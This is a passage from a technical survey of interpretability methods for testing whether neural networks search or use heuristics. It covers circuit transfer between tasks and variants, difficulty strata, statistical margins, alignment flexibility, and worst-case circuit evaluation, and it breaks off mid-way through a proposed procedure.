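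The data came from 150 interventions for each of the 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R. The researchers averaged the model's output probabilities over each set of 150, fitted the formula to 70% of the resulting distributions, and used held-out ones for the test. They measured agreement with Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no overlap. These are the results for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on one task:

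| High-level model | Answer first in group | Answer in middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Every group equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The combined model averages 0.95. The position-only model averages 0.44, which is worse than treating all groups as equally likely, because it puts all its probability on one group and is often wrong. The middle rows also show that testing only one type of question would be misleading, since the lexical mechanism would look unnecessary if every question asked for the first item in a group.

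Each target distribution is an average over 150 runs, so a similarity of 0.95 does not mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers. If the network answered "jam" with certainty in half of the runs and "ale" with certainty in the other half, the average would be the same as if it had given the two answers equal probability every time. The score therefore can't show whether the network blends the mechanisms on each input or switches between them from one input to the next.

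The mixture also changes with the surrounding text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the groups. The results stayed stable at first, but the lexical mechanism weakened as they added more filler. At 10,000 tokens, the positional information for the first half of the list had almost vanished, except for the first group. A mixture fitted on short prompts would therefore not describe the same model on long ones.

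### One circuit for two tasks

The most direct evidence about averaging comes from research on circuits. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out that the usual method for finding a circuit assumes a single mechanism. Researchers score every connection in the network by how much it contributes to the answer on each example, average the scores over the dataset, and keep the highest-scoring connections. This method returns one circuit whether or not the examples have anything in common.

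To see what happens when they don't, Rai and colleagues mixed simple addition, such as "10 + 50 =", with entity binding, where each prompt lists which object is in which box and ends with a question about the contents of one box. They found a circuit for each task and a third for an equal mixture of the two, keeping 5% of the connections each time. They then evaluated all three circuits on new examples of each task.

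They scored the circuits with the faithfulness ratio f from Mueller and colleagues. The "empty" network takes all its activations from a different prompt. Suppose the full network favours the correct answer by 5 points on average and the empty network favours the wrong one by 1. A circuit that favours the correct answer by 4.5 then scores (4.5 + 1)/(5 + 1) = 0.92. A circuit that favours the wrong answer by 2 scores (−2 + 1)/(5 + 1) = −0.17, which is below the empty network's score of 0. A circuit scores above 1 if it favours the correct answer more strongly than the full network does.

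These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta:

| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| 50/50 mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, so the network seems to use different components for each. But the circuit from the mixture does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Of its connections, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the binding circuit, and 2% in neither. The network has roughly a million connections, so keeping 5% leaves about 50,000, which is enough for two mechanisms.

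Scoring the two kinds of input separately would not reveal the mixture of mechanisms, because the combined circuit scores well on both. In the invented IIA example, by contrast, separate scores showed that the network searched only on easy inputs. To detect the mixture here, a researcher would have to find a new circuit for each kind of input and check whether it transfers to the other. In the same way, a single circuit found on a mix of easy and hard mazes could be faithful on both even if the network searched only on the hard ones.

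Rai and colleagues tested ten combinations of task pair and model with the same method for scoring connections, and every mixed circuit scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks. With a cruder method, the result did not hold for the mixture of arithmetic and binding, which scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on binding, so it was in effect a circuit for arithmetic alone. They conclude only that a faithful circuit can combine mechanisms without the score showing it.

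They also varied the proportions in steps of 10%. Across most of the range, both tasks scored nearly as well as with their own circuits, so the effect does not need an even split. But the experiment did not go below 10%, and inputs that require search may be much rarer than that. Rai and colleagues warn that a circuit may capture only part of a mechanism that the model uses on a small subset of examples. A circuit could then leave out most of the search and still have a high average score.

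### Variants of the same task

A single task may involve several mechanisms, which is a more practical concern than researchers mixing addition with entity binding by accident. To test for this, Rai and colleagues built 32 variants of four tasks: addition, entity binding, sequence completion, where the model continues a repeated pattern, and the task with Mary and John, where it must name the person who receives something. The variants differed in wording, number of items or kind of names. In three models, the researchers found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants.

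For a circuit from variant i tested on variant j, the shortfall is

Δ = f(circuit j, data j) − f(circuit i, data j).

This compares the borrowed circuit with the one found on variant j itself, using the same test prompts. A small shortfall could be due to chance, so the researchers compute a noise floor for each variant. They draw two random samples, with replacement, from its 200 test prompts, score the variant's own circuit on both, and record the difference. They repeat this 2,000 times and set the floor at the 95th percentile of the differences. A transfer fails only if the shortfall exceeds the larger of the two variants' floors. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points, and the floors ranged from 1.3 to 21.9. The researchers excluded one further variant, which had a floor of about 122 points because the full and empty networks scored almost the same on it and the ratio divides by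 their difference.

Of the 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither:

| Task | Both directions | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the recipient | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The total averages over different tasks, and 101 of the 136 pairs come from entity binding. Every sequence-completion pair transferred in both directions, but only 3 of the 21 pairs for naming the recipient did.

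The seven pairs for which transfer failed in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. Three of them come from replacing names such as Mary with labels such as "Person X", which broke transfer in all three models. Another three compare questions about the last of eight boxes with questions about an earlier box.

One-way transfers are harder to interpret, because one circuit may contain the other's mechanism along with something more, or the two may partly overlap. The scoring rule also contributes to the asymmetry, since it penalises scores that are too low but not scores that are too high. In the Qwen model, the circuit for questions about the eighth box scores 1.22 on questions about the first, while the first-box circuit scores 0.80 on them. This counts as a successful transfer, although both circuits are about equally far from the full network's score of 1. The reverse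 transfer clearly fails, with the first-box circuit scoring 0.27 on eighth-box questions and the eighth-box circuit scoring 0.93.

The noise floors account for the choice of test prompts, but not for the choice of prompts used to find the circuit, which could also cause substantial variation. When Rai and colleagues found circuits on two separate halves of the same variant, only 58% of the connections that appeared in either circuit appeared in both. The median overlap was 54% for pairs of variants that transferred both ways and 45% for pairs that failed both ways. Some of the smaller transfer failures may therefore reflect unstable circuits.

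The binding results also don't fully match the three mechanisms that Gur-Arieh and colleagues identified. They found that models rely on position at both ends of a list, which suggests that questions about the first and last boxes should share a circuit. In Llama, circuits for the first and eighth boxes failed to transfer in either direction. The two circuits might still perform the same computation, but use different components to retrieve answers from different positions.

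Successful transfer doesn't establish a single mechanism either. No arithmetic pair failed in both directions, but Rai and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Nikankin and colleagues that language models add numbers with a "bag of heuristics" instead of one algorithm. If a model uses the same heuristics for every variant, the variants' circuits will contain the same mixture and transfer well. Comparing variants therefore doesn't reveal differences among the examples within each one.

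### Grouping examples by what the network does

Rai and colleagues therefore propose grouping the examples before looking for circuits, using the network's internal behaviour instead of labels chosen by researchers. Their automated version, DCD-Cluster, works as follows:

1. For each example, score every connection by its contribution to the answer.
2. Keep the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total contribution, and record only which connections are in the set.
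3. Compress these records to 20 numbers per example and group similar examples with a standard clustering algorithm.
4. Find a circuit for each group and test it on examples from all groups.

The last step is to check whether the model uses different mechanisms for different groups. If it does, each circuit should work on some examples and fail on others. The researchers compared the results with those from random groups of examples.

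On mixtures of different tasks, every cluster contained examples from only one task. With GPT-2, for example, the method formed three clusters of sequence-completion prompts and four of recipient prompts. The circuits from each task scored highly on that task and near zero on almost all examples of the other. Circuits from random groups, which contained both tasks, worked on both.

Within a single task, the method did best on the seven pairs that did not transfer in either direction. It placed between 87% and 100% of examples in clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random assignment. The circuits separated less cleanly, with different circuits clearly covering different variants in four of the seven pairs and a weaker pattern in a fifth. Random groups produced a boundary between variants in two of the seven. For the pairs that transferred in at least one direction, the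 clusters were not consistently more structured than random groups.

Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms. The clusters depend on contribution scores that only approximate what each connection does, and on several choices in the clustering. For the experiments within a task, the researchers also had to tell the algorithm how many groups to form, because the automatic method produced too many. Someone looking for an unknown heuristic would not know that number. Rare mechanisms would be even harder to find. Each mixture had 1,000 examples, so a heuristic used on 1% of them would provide only ten examples for forming a group, finding its circuit and testing it.

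## How should test inputs be divided by difficulty?

Researchers who suspect that a network falls back on a heuristic can decide beforehand which inputs should require search and collect enough of them, instead of grouping examples by what the network does. The results will depend on how they define difficulty. They could base the definition on a property of the problem, the failures of a weaker solver, disagreement between search and a particular heuristic, or the network's own errors.

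### Properties of the problem

For some problems, researchers can calculate the depth, such as the lookahead of a graph, and the branching, which is the number of options at each step. Both depend only on the problem, so the network's behaviour can't influence which stratum an input falls into. On inputs with a high lookahead, a shallow search can't identify the right step.

Other properties tend to change with depth, however. A graph with a lookahead of 12 has at least 24 edges, whereas four edges are enough for a lookahead of 2. Unless researchers pad the easy graphs with irrelevant edges, the hard graphs will be longer inputs. Length alone can change the mechanism, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues found when they added filler sentences to their lists. A lower IIA at high lookahead might therefore result from longer inputs rather than deeper searches.

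The chance of guessing correctly also changes with depth, because a graph of fixed size has room for fewer branches as they get longer. A network that picks a branch at random could therefore do better on the deeper graphs. Holding the number of branches constant across strata removes this problem.

The best boundaries also depend on the kind of search. A program that visits states one at a time takes longer with every extra state. Path-merging can double the lookahead in each round, so lookaheads from 5 to 8 all take three rounds and those from 9 to 16 take four. For a network that might use path-merging, strata of 1, 2, 3–4, 5–8 and 9–16 make more sense than strata of equal width.

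### Failure of a weaker solver

Many problems have no formula like the one for lookahead. For these, researchers can use a weaker solver to find inputs on which its heuristics fail, as Jenner and colleagues did in chess. Some of these inputs may still not require search.

The easy stratum can also contain hard inputs, because a weak solver gets some of them right by luck. If there are only two options, it will guess correctly about half the time, and those inputs will count as easy. Researchers can reduce this contamination by training several weak solvers from different random starting weights and calling an input easy only if all of them solve it. This helps less if the solvers share a bias that favours the right answer.

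### Disagreement between search and a named heuristic

A more direct approach is to write down the rival heuristic, compare its answers with those of search, and put all and only the inputs on which they differ in the hard stratum, whatever their length or depth. For the row heuristic, this separates straight mazes from crossed mazes. Ye and colleagues' graphs of two separate chains serve the same purpose for the rule that two vertices are connected if both have many edges.

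The drawback is that researchers have to guess the right heuristic. A network that had memorised all four mazes would answer correctly in both strata, and the comparison with the row heuristic would not reveal the memorisation. Researchers can test several heuristics, but the network may use one that isn't on their list.

Even when search and the heuristic agree on two inputs separately, they can predict different outputs after an intervention that swaps a value from one input's run into the other's. Researchers therefore need to compute the predictions again for each pair of inputs.

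### The network's own errors

The easiest measure of difficulty to obtain is whether the network gets an input wrong, or how little probability it gives the right answer. In Saparov and colleagues' naive-trained network, this would roughly locate the lookahead at which accuracy collapses. But the network still gets about a quarter of the graphs just beyond that point right, so this measure would class them as easy.

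Measuring difficulty by the network's own errors is circular if researchers then use the strata to test for search. A wrong answer already disagrees with search before any swap, so the high-level model starts at a disadvantage in the error stratum. In the stratum of correct answers, agreement is guaranteed when the base and source are the same input. Errors also don't show that search is absent, since in many of the forgotten chess puzzles Leela used look-ahead and still played the wrong move.

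A network's errors may not track differences in its internal processing at all. *Do ResNets Route?* (2026) measures how complex the interactions inside two image classifiers are on each of 10,000 images. The correlation between loss and the effective number of interactions was only 0.031 in one network and 0.027 in the other. For difficulty measures that don't use the correct label, the correlation was at most 0.088. Inputs differed mainly in which interactions dominated, not in how many there were. These networks don't search, but the result shows that a network can process inputs differently without those differences tracking difficulty.

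In a test of search, it is best to divide inputs into strata by a property of the problem. If no suitable property exists, a weaker solver is a reasonable substitute. Named heuristics are most useful for choosing interventions within each stratum, and the network's errors should be treated as results.

### Filling the table

Researchers should write down the difficulty measure, the boundaries, the rival heuristics and the number of interventions before they examine the network. Otherwise they can move a boundary until the results look good. For example, Saparov and colleagues trained a network on lookaheads up to 12. Someone who had seen where its accuracy starts to fall could define "hard" as lookaheads of 10 to 14 and report that the network performs well on hard graphs.

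Each intervention has a base and a source, so two strata produce four kinds of pair. A high score on discriminating interventions means something different for each:

| | Easy source | Hard source |
|---|---|---|
| Easy base | The network searches even where a heuristic would be enough | A run on an easy input can use a value computed on a hard one |
| Hard base | A run on a hard input can use a value computed on an easy one | The search variable carries over between hard inputs |

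If all four scores are high, the network probably computes the same variable in the same form on easy and hard inputs. If the score is high only when both inputs are hard, the network probably falls back on a heuristic for easy inputs. If scores are high within each stratum but low for mixed pairs, the result is harder to interpret, because the network might search in both strata but store the variable differently in each.

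The number of interventions determines how precise each score is. If the true rate of agreement is p and the n interventions are independent, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n ).

With 100 interventions and a true rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/100), or about plus or minus 10 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many interventions. The margin for the difference between two such scores is about 14 points, so 100 interventions per cell are enough to distinguish a network that always searches from one that never does, but not to detect a small change. The formula is also unreliable near 0% and 100%. After 100 successes in 100 trials, it gives a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 96% to 100%.

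Each cell needs the same number of interventions, however common its stratum is. Filling four cells with 100 interventions each, without using any input twice, takes 400 easy and 400 hard inputs. If only 2.5% of inputs are hard, as in the chess database, researchers would have to screen about 16,000 to find 400 hard ones. Five strata would produce 25 cells, which is a good reason to use only a few strata.

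*TopoBench* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles for language models, shows what scoring each difficulty tier separately can add. It measures task accuracy, not IIA, on three tiers of nominally 100 puzzles each. In one experimental condition on a puzzle called Bridges, accuracy stayed above 90% on easy puzzles but fell from 82% to 43% on medium ones and from 32% to 8% on hard ones. Pooled accuracy fell by 21 points, which doesn't match the change in any of the three tiers.

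Within each cell, researchers should report discriminating interventions separately, and do so for each variable. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tests the task with Mary and John on three versions of GPT-2: a model trained further to concentrate the behaviour in a small circuit, a comparison circuit, and the unmodified model. When the researchers swapped the components that write out the recipient's name, the IIAs were 99.5%, 98.5% and 99.5%. When they swapped components that act earlier, the IIAs were 93.0%, 73.5% and 64.5%. Averaging the two variables would shrink the gap between the first and last models from 28.5 points to about 14. This example compares networks, not search with a heuristic, but including a variable on which nearly every network scores high would shrink either kind of difference.

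### Pairs that share inputs

The margin of error assumes that the interventions are independent, but they aren't when pairs share inputs. Ten hard inputs form 90 ordered pairs of different inputs, and each input appears in 18 of them, nine times as the base and nine as the source. If the network doesn't search on one of the ten, that input alone could distort 20% of the results averaged in the score.

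Suppose researchers use each source r times, and let ρ measure how similar the results for the same source are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If no other inputs are shared, n interventions are worth about

n / (1 + (r − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 100 interventions from ten sources and a ρ of 0.2, this is about 36, and the margin at a true rate of 50% grows from 10 to 16 points. If the source completely determines the result, the 100 interventions are worth only ten, and the margin is 31 points.

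The simplest remedy is to use each input once. If there are too few hard inputs for that, researchers can estimate the uncertainty by resampling inputs, along with all the pairs they belong to, instead of individual pairs. Running more pairs from the same ten inputs makes the score for those inputs more precise but provides little evidence about other hard inputs.

### One alignment or one for each stratum?

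A low score on hard inputs may also mean that the alignment is wrong there. DAS learns an alignment from a sample of interventions, and if most of them involve only easy inputs, the alignment will mainly fit those. Training one alignment on equal numbers of interventions from every cell prevents this. Researchers can instead train a separate alignment for each stratum, in case the network stores the search variable in different places on easy and hard inputs. But this also gives them more freedom to find an alignment that fits even when the network isn't searching.

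Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show how serious this problem can be. They prove that if alignments can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for finite pieces of text.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
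- From every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room to lay out the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions that use only values produced by actual inputs, as interchange interventions do. It relies on each input producing different activations, which therefore identify the input. An unrestricted alignment can recover the input from them, compute what the algorithm would do, and produce activations that make the remaining layers give the required output. The alignment then does the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

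The proof shows that such an alignment exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data. Sutter and colleagues learned non-linear alignments for language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the task of naming the recipient. These alignments reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights, which can't do the task and so don't meet the fifth assumption. With linear alignments, the 410-million-parameter model approached a perfect score only once it was fully trained.

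Flexible alignments do not always succeed. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, the IIA for one of the three algorithms stayed near 50% even with a non-linear alignment, apparently because the alignment was still too simple. On the recipient task, alignments failed when the test prompts used names absent from training. A held-out test is therefore much more informative if it includes new kinds of input, such as unfamiliar vertex numbers or graph shapes, and not just new samples of the same kind.

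Using only linear alignments reduces the danger but does not remove it. Pîslar and colleagues used linear alignments on a GPT-2 model that adds three numbers. A high-level model whose only variable is the complete sum scored perfectly at every layer, including early layers where other tests indicated the network had not yet added anything. The alignment could use 256 dimensions, enough to carry everything the network needed to compute the sum later.

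Training a separate alignment for each stratum adds to the risk because the hard stratum usually has the fewest inputs, which makes them easier to memorise. With two flexible alignments, a network that never searches could score well in both strata. It's therefore better to start with one linear alignment trained on balanced data. If it scores low on hard inputs, researchers can train a second alignment on hard inputs alone, test it on new kinds of hard input, and repeat the procedure on an untrained network. A high score on the trained network and a low one on the untrained network would suggest that the trained network represents the variable in a different place or form on hard inputs. Researchers should also test each alignment on the other stratum, since two alignments that each score well only on their own stratum don't establish that the network uses two algorithms.

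### Different circuits for the same computation

The same question applies to circuits, because a circuit found on hard inputs may look different from one found on easy inputs even if the network does the same thing on both. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by dividing inputs by how often their words occur in the network's training text.

In the copying task, each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten distracting words, and then the first five words again, and the model had to produce the target. The researchers built four bands, from low-frequency to very high-frequency words, and a control condition that sampled words in proportion to their frequency. They used only lowercase words and matched word lengths across the bands. For each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they found a circuit in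 each of the five conditions on three independent samples, for a total of 75 circuits.

In every model, two circuits from the same band shared slightly more connections than two from different bands. In the largest model, shared connections made up 38.5% of the connections found in either circuit for same-band pairs and 36.6% for different-band pairs. In the four larger models, the circuits for low-frequency words were also larger. A researcher who compared only the circuits' structure could conclude that the network has specialised mechanisms for rare and common words.

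The transfer tests did not support that conclusion. The researchers took the connections common to all five conditions and added those specific to one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the circuit's own band. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch "phantom specialization" because the circuits differ in structure, but there is no reliable evidence that they compute different things.

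Whole circuits transferred less evenly. In the largest model, circuits found on the two high-frequency bands were right on 72% of prompts from the two low-frequency bands, while circuits found on the low-frequency bands averaged about 83% on their own prompts. The researchers attribute the asymmetry to size, since the larger low-frequency circuits contain most of the connections in the smaller high-frequency ones. This is plausible, but it also means that a circuit found on common words can leave out connections that matter for rare ones.

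They also ran interchange interventions between bands, replacing the activations at the last position with those from a source prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output matched the source prompt's target at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands, and scores within and across bands differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. However, they report these scores at the layer where swapping worked best, which was at or near the end of the network. The activations there may already hold the finished answer, and swapping it would work even if the network had computed it differently in each band. The test is therefore better evidence that the network stores the answer in the same way across bands than that it finds the answer in the same way.

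### Could the tests have found two mechanisms?

A negative result means little if the method can't detect a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two known rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, disabling the attention heads in the later layers damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and disabling the feed-forward stages did the reverse.

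In those six models, the method clearly found two mechanisms. Circuits for the same rule transferred almost perfectly between samples. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. Their average transfer was −6%, compared with 81% to 97% between frequency bands. But the two rules were unusually easy to separate, because each applied to half of the training prompts and relied on different components. The researchers acknowledge that the control doesn't show the method would detect competing mechanisms in ordinary pretrained models.

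The transfer test can also miss small effects. Depending on the model, an own-band advantage had to be at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. These figures are optimistic because the 15 comparisons for each model came from three samples and shared circuits. A heuristic that affected 1% of the inputs in a band could change accuracy by at most one point, so it would probably go unnoticed.

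The test did detect an own-band advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points in all five models. The researchers attribute it to the way they disabled connections, because it vanished when they set the activations to zero. But that change also reduced the three largest models to near-chance accuracy, which left little to measure. When they used average activations instead, the advantage in those three models was 5 to 7 points, but it varied too much to be statistically significant. Slight specialisation therefore remains possible.

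Word frequency also doesn't measure search difficulty. The task requires no search, and the four larger models were right on at least 93% of prompts in every band, so the study doesn't show that networks use the same mechanism on easy and hard mazes. Its results do make structural differences between circuits weak evidence for two mechanisms, especially since independent samples from a single band also produced different circuits. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits from the same band.

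Researchers should find several circuits or alignments within each stratum and test each one on both strata before attributing a difference between strata to a change of mechanism. A change of mechanism becomes credible if the circuits or alignments transfer much worse between strata than between samples of the same stratum. Two different heuristics would also fail to transfer, so researchers would still need interventions that distinguish search from heuristics to identify one of the mechanisms as search.

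## How can one find the inputs on which the claimed algorithm fails?

Strata fixed in advance expose only failures whose frequency varies with the chosen measure of difficulty. Suppose a path-finding network searches on every graph except those where the edge into the goal comes last in the input. In graphs with 40 edges in random order, this happens in about one input in 40, regardless of the lookahead. The score in every stratum would fall by a similar few points, so comparing strata would not reveal the failure. Stratifying by the position of that edge would reveal it, but researchers would be unlikely to think of doing so in advance.

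Such failures are easier to find if researchers score every intervention separately, sort the scores and read the worst cases.

### From the mean to the worst case

Once the scores are sorted, researchers can report the maximum disagreement or a high percentile, such as the 99th, instead of the mean. The 99th percentile is the value that 99% of the scores do not exceed. A single bad case can raise the maximum. But the maximum can only rise as a sample grows, so comparing maxima from samples of different sizes is misleading. A percentile avoids this problem, but failures that are too rare will not change it.

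IIA isn't much use here, because each intervention either succeeds or fails. One failure sets the maximum error to 1, while the 99th percentile stays at 0 until more than 1% of interventions fail. Sorting requires a graded measure such as KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. If M(t) is the full network's probability for token t, and C(t) is the circuit's, then

KL = Σ M(t) ln( M(t) / C(t) ),

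where the sum runs over all tokens. Identical distributions have a KL of 0. If the full network is almost certain of one token, the KL is roughly −ln of the circuit's probability for that token. A KL of 0.7 then means that the circuit gives the token about 50%, and a KL of 5 means that it gives it less than 1%.

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) made an early systematic attempt to evaluate circuits this way. They tested three published circuits:

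- GPT-2 small's circuit for naming the recipient, a task known as indirect object identification;
- a four-layer model's "docstring" circuit, which reads a Python function with a half-written description and predicts the next parameter to describe;
- GPT-2 small's "greater-than" circuit, which completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year.

For each task, they paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 patch prompts, for a million pairs. They ran the network on the first prompt in each pair but gave every connection outside the circuit the value it takes on the patch prompt, a method called resample ablation. If the circuit alone determines the output, the choice of patch prompt should make no difference.

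Any prompt could meet any patch prompt in this test. The researchers also ran an easier version with a million matched pairs, as in the original datasets. On the recipient task, for example, matched prompts share the same place and object. These are the KL divergences from the full network:

| | Recipient | Docstring | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any patch prompt: mean | 5.15 | 3.91 | 2.09 |
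| Any patch prompt: 99th percentile | 9.25 | 8.03 | 4.23 |
| Any patch prompt: maximum | 14.64 | 12.07 | 5.31 |
| Matched: mean | 0.59 | 1.38 | 0.08 |
| Matched: 99th percentile | 2.49 | 4.57 | 0.33 |
| Matched: maximum | 8.83 | 9.97 | 0.60 |

With unrestricted patch prompts, the recipient circuit's mean KL of 5.15 is already poor. If the full network is certain of an answer, a KL of 5.15 means the circuit gives that answer a probability of only about 0.6%. The matched pairs better show how a mean can hide failures. Their mean KL of 0.59 corresponds to a probability of about 55%, but their maximum of 8.83, more than 15 standard deviations above the mean, corresponds to about 0.015%.

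Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the harder test by arguing that the published explanation of the recipient circuit depends on the names, not on the place or the object, so changing the place and object outside the circuit should do no harm. This is a fair test of the explanation, although the circuit's discoverers used only matched prompts.

The result also depends on what counts as part of the circuit. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso kept only the connections in the circuit. A looser test keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one connection in the circuit, and Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The looser test could easily hide the worst cases.

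### Reading the worst cases

The worst prompt pairs on the recipient task look ordinary. In the worst one, Tiffany and Sean go to the house, and Sean gives someone a basketball. The full network's top answer is "Tiffany", while the circuit's is "them". In the patch prompt, Samuel and Adam go to the garden and Daniel gives someone a drink, so "them" is a sensible answer there. Components outside the circuit probably carried that answer over from the patch prompt.

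A romantic object, either a kiss or a necklace, appears in six of the ten worst pairs, although the dataset uses its eight objects equally often. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso then grouped the million pairs by object and found that the circuit did especially badly on these two at the highest percentiles. They suggest that some components outside the circuit are dormant in ordinary contexts and become active when the object is romantic, but they have not identified any.

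Ten pairs can fit more than one pattern, however. Judging by the names, a man gives something to a woman in all ten, and every patch prompt mentions only men. The list of the ten worst matched pairs helps to show whether the romantic objects or the genders matter. Seven of those pairs involve a kiss or a necklace, but the pattern of men giving to women disappears. This favours the romantic objects, though they don't explain the four pairs among the first ten that involve a basketball.

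On the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs share one patch prompt, whose parameters include "file". In all seven, the circuit's top answer is "file", which isn't in the original prompt. These seven pairs may not reflect a general pattern, because every patch prompt occurs in 1,000 pairs and a single odd one can fill the list of worst pairs. The researchers could not statistically confirm any explanation for the docstring failures.

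The greater-than circuit is more robust. Even in its ten worst cases, its top answer matches the full network's. Those cases can be explained by their late years, for which KL can reach higher values. After 1694, only the five years from 95 to 99 are possible, whereas the patch prompts' years end in 01 and allow 98. If the network gave every permitted year the same probability and a circuit followed the patch prompt completely, the circuit's KL would be ln(98/5), about 3.0, for 1694, but only ln(98/49), about 0.7, for 1650. A high score is therefore a reason to look at an input, but does not by itself show that the network used a different mechanism.

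### What a percentile can guarantee

A percentile calculated from a sample may be lower than the true one. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore derive an upper bound that holds with a chosen confidence. Let x be the true p-th percentile, with p written as a fraction. Draw n independent scores, sort them from lowest to highest, and choose a small slack ε. Take the score at rank k = ⌈(p + ε)n⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, and call it x̂. Then

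Pr( x̂ ≥ x ) = F(k − 1; n, p),

where F(k − 1; n, p) is the probability of at most k − 1 successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability p. The reason is that x̂ can be too low only if at least k of the n scores fall below the true percentile, and each score does so with probability p.

For the 99th percentile, a slack of 0.005 and 95% confidence, the formula requires 1,049 samples. The rank k is then 1,044, so the bound is the sixth-highest score. On average, ten or eleven scores exceed the true 99th percentile, and the bound fails only if five or fewer do. Researchers could get the same confidence from the highest of 299 scores, but that bound would usually be much looser.

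The bound limits how many inputs can score worse than x̂, but not how much worse. If a network doesn't search on one input in 1,000, a sample of 1,049 will contain no such input about 35% of the time. If the sample contains one, its score will probably be among the five above the bound and so won't affect the guarantee.

A larger sample helps only in proportion to its size. For a 95% chance of including at least one input of a kind that has frequency q, researchers need about 3/q samples, which is 3,000 for one input in a thousand and three million for one in a million. Sampling would be hopeless for finding graphs with lookaheads above 6 among Saparov and colleagues' naive graphs.

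The formula also assumes independent samples, but pairs made from the same 1,000 prompts are not independent. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest treating their million pairs as only 1,000 samples, which lowers the confidence to about 93% for the same percentile and slack. The guarantee also applies only to the distribution they sampled, so it can't cover a ninth object.

### Optimisation and proof

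Researchers can also actively look for failures. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divided the weights of a 67-million-parameter language model into nearly 10,000 small pieces. On average, only about 205 pieces matter at each position in a text. If the division is right, weakening the others in any combination should leave the output almost unchanged.

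Random combinations did little damage, raising the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84. The researchers then used gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the combination in whatever direction increases the damage. The KL divergence from the original model depended heavily on how long they continued:

| Optimisation steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
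| 320 | 40.2 |

The same decomposition looks fairly robust after 20 optimisation steps and not at all robust after 160. Reports of a worst case found by optimisation should therefore include the amount of optimisation used. Bushnaq and colleagues add that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable. Their optimisation varied the ablations, not the inputs, so it doesn't identify the texts on which an explanation is most likely to fail.

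Proof can replace sampling when the network is small. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) place a copy of the circuit beside the full network and feed both the same input. A verification program tries to prove that their outputs stay within a set distance of each other for every input in a continuous region around given images. Across four image datasets, circuits found by sampling met this standard in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, while those found with the verifier met it in 100% and were only slightly larger.

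Verification is slow. On one dataset, finding a circuit took about 3,000 seconds with the verifier and a quarter of a second without it. Current verifiers also can't handle the largest models. Even where they work, the guarantee covers only the neighbourhoods that researchers choose, so a guarantee around easy inputs would not extend to hard ones.

### Finding inputs that break a claim of search

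These methods suggest a procedure for testing whether a path-finding network always searches:

1. Choose a heuristic and generate graphs on which its first step is wrong. If the heuristic is "go to the neighbour with the most outgoing edges", for example, give a wrong neighbour several extra edges. For comparison, generate graphs on which the heuristic is right, with the same lookahead and the same numbers of vertices and edges.
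2. Combine the graphs into bases and sources, and calculate the output that search predicts after each swap. Measure disagreement as −ln q, where q is the network's probability for that output.
3. Make a small change to one of the graphs, such as redirecting an edge or exchanging two vertex numbers. Recalculate the prediction, and keep the change if the disagreement rises. Discard any graph that has no path to the goal or more than one correct first step. Repeat from many starting graphs and record the number of attempts.
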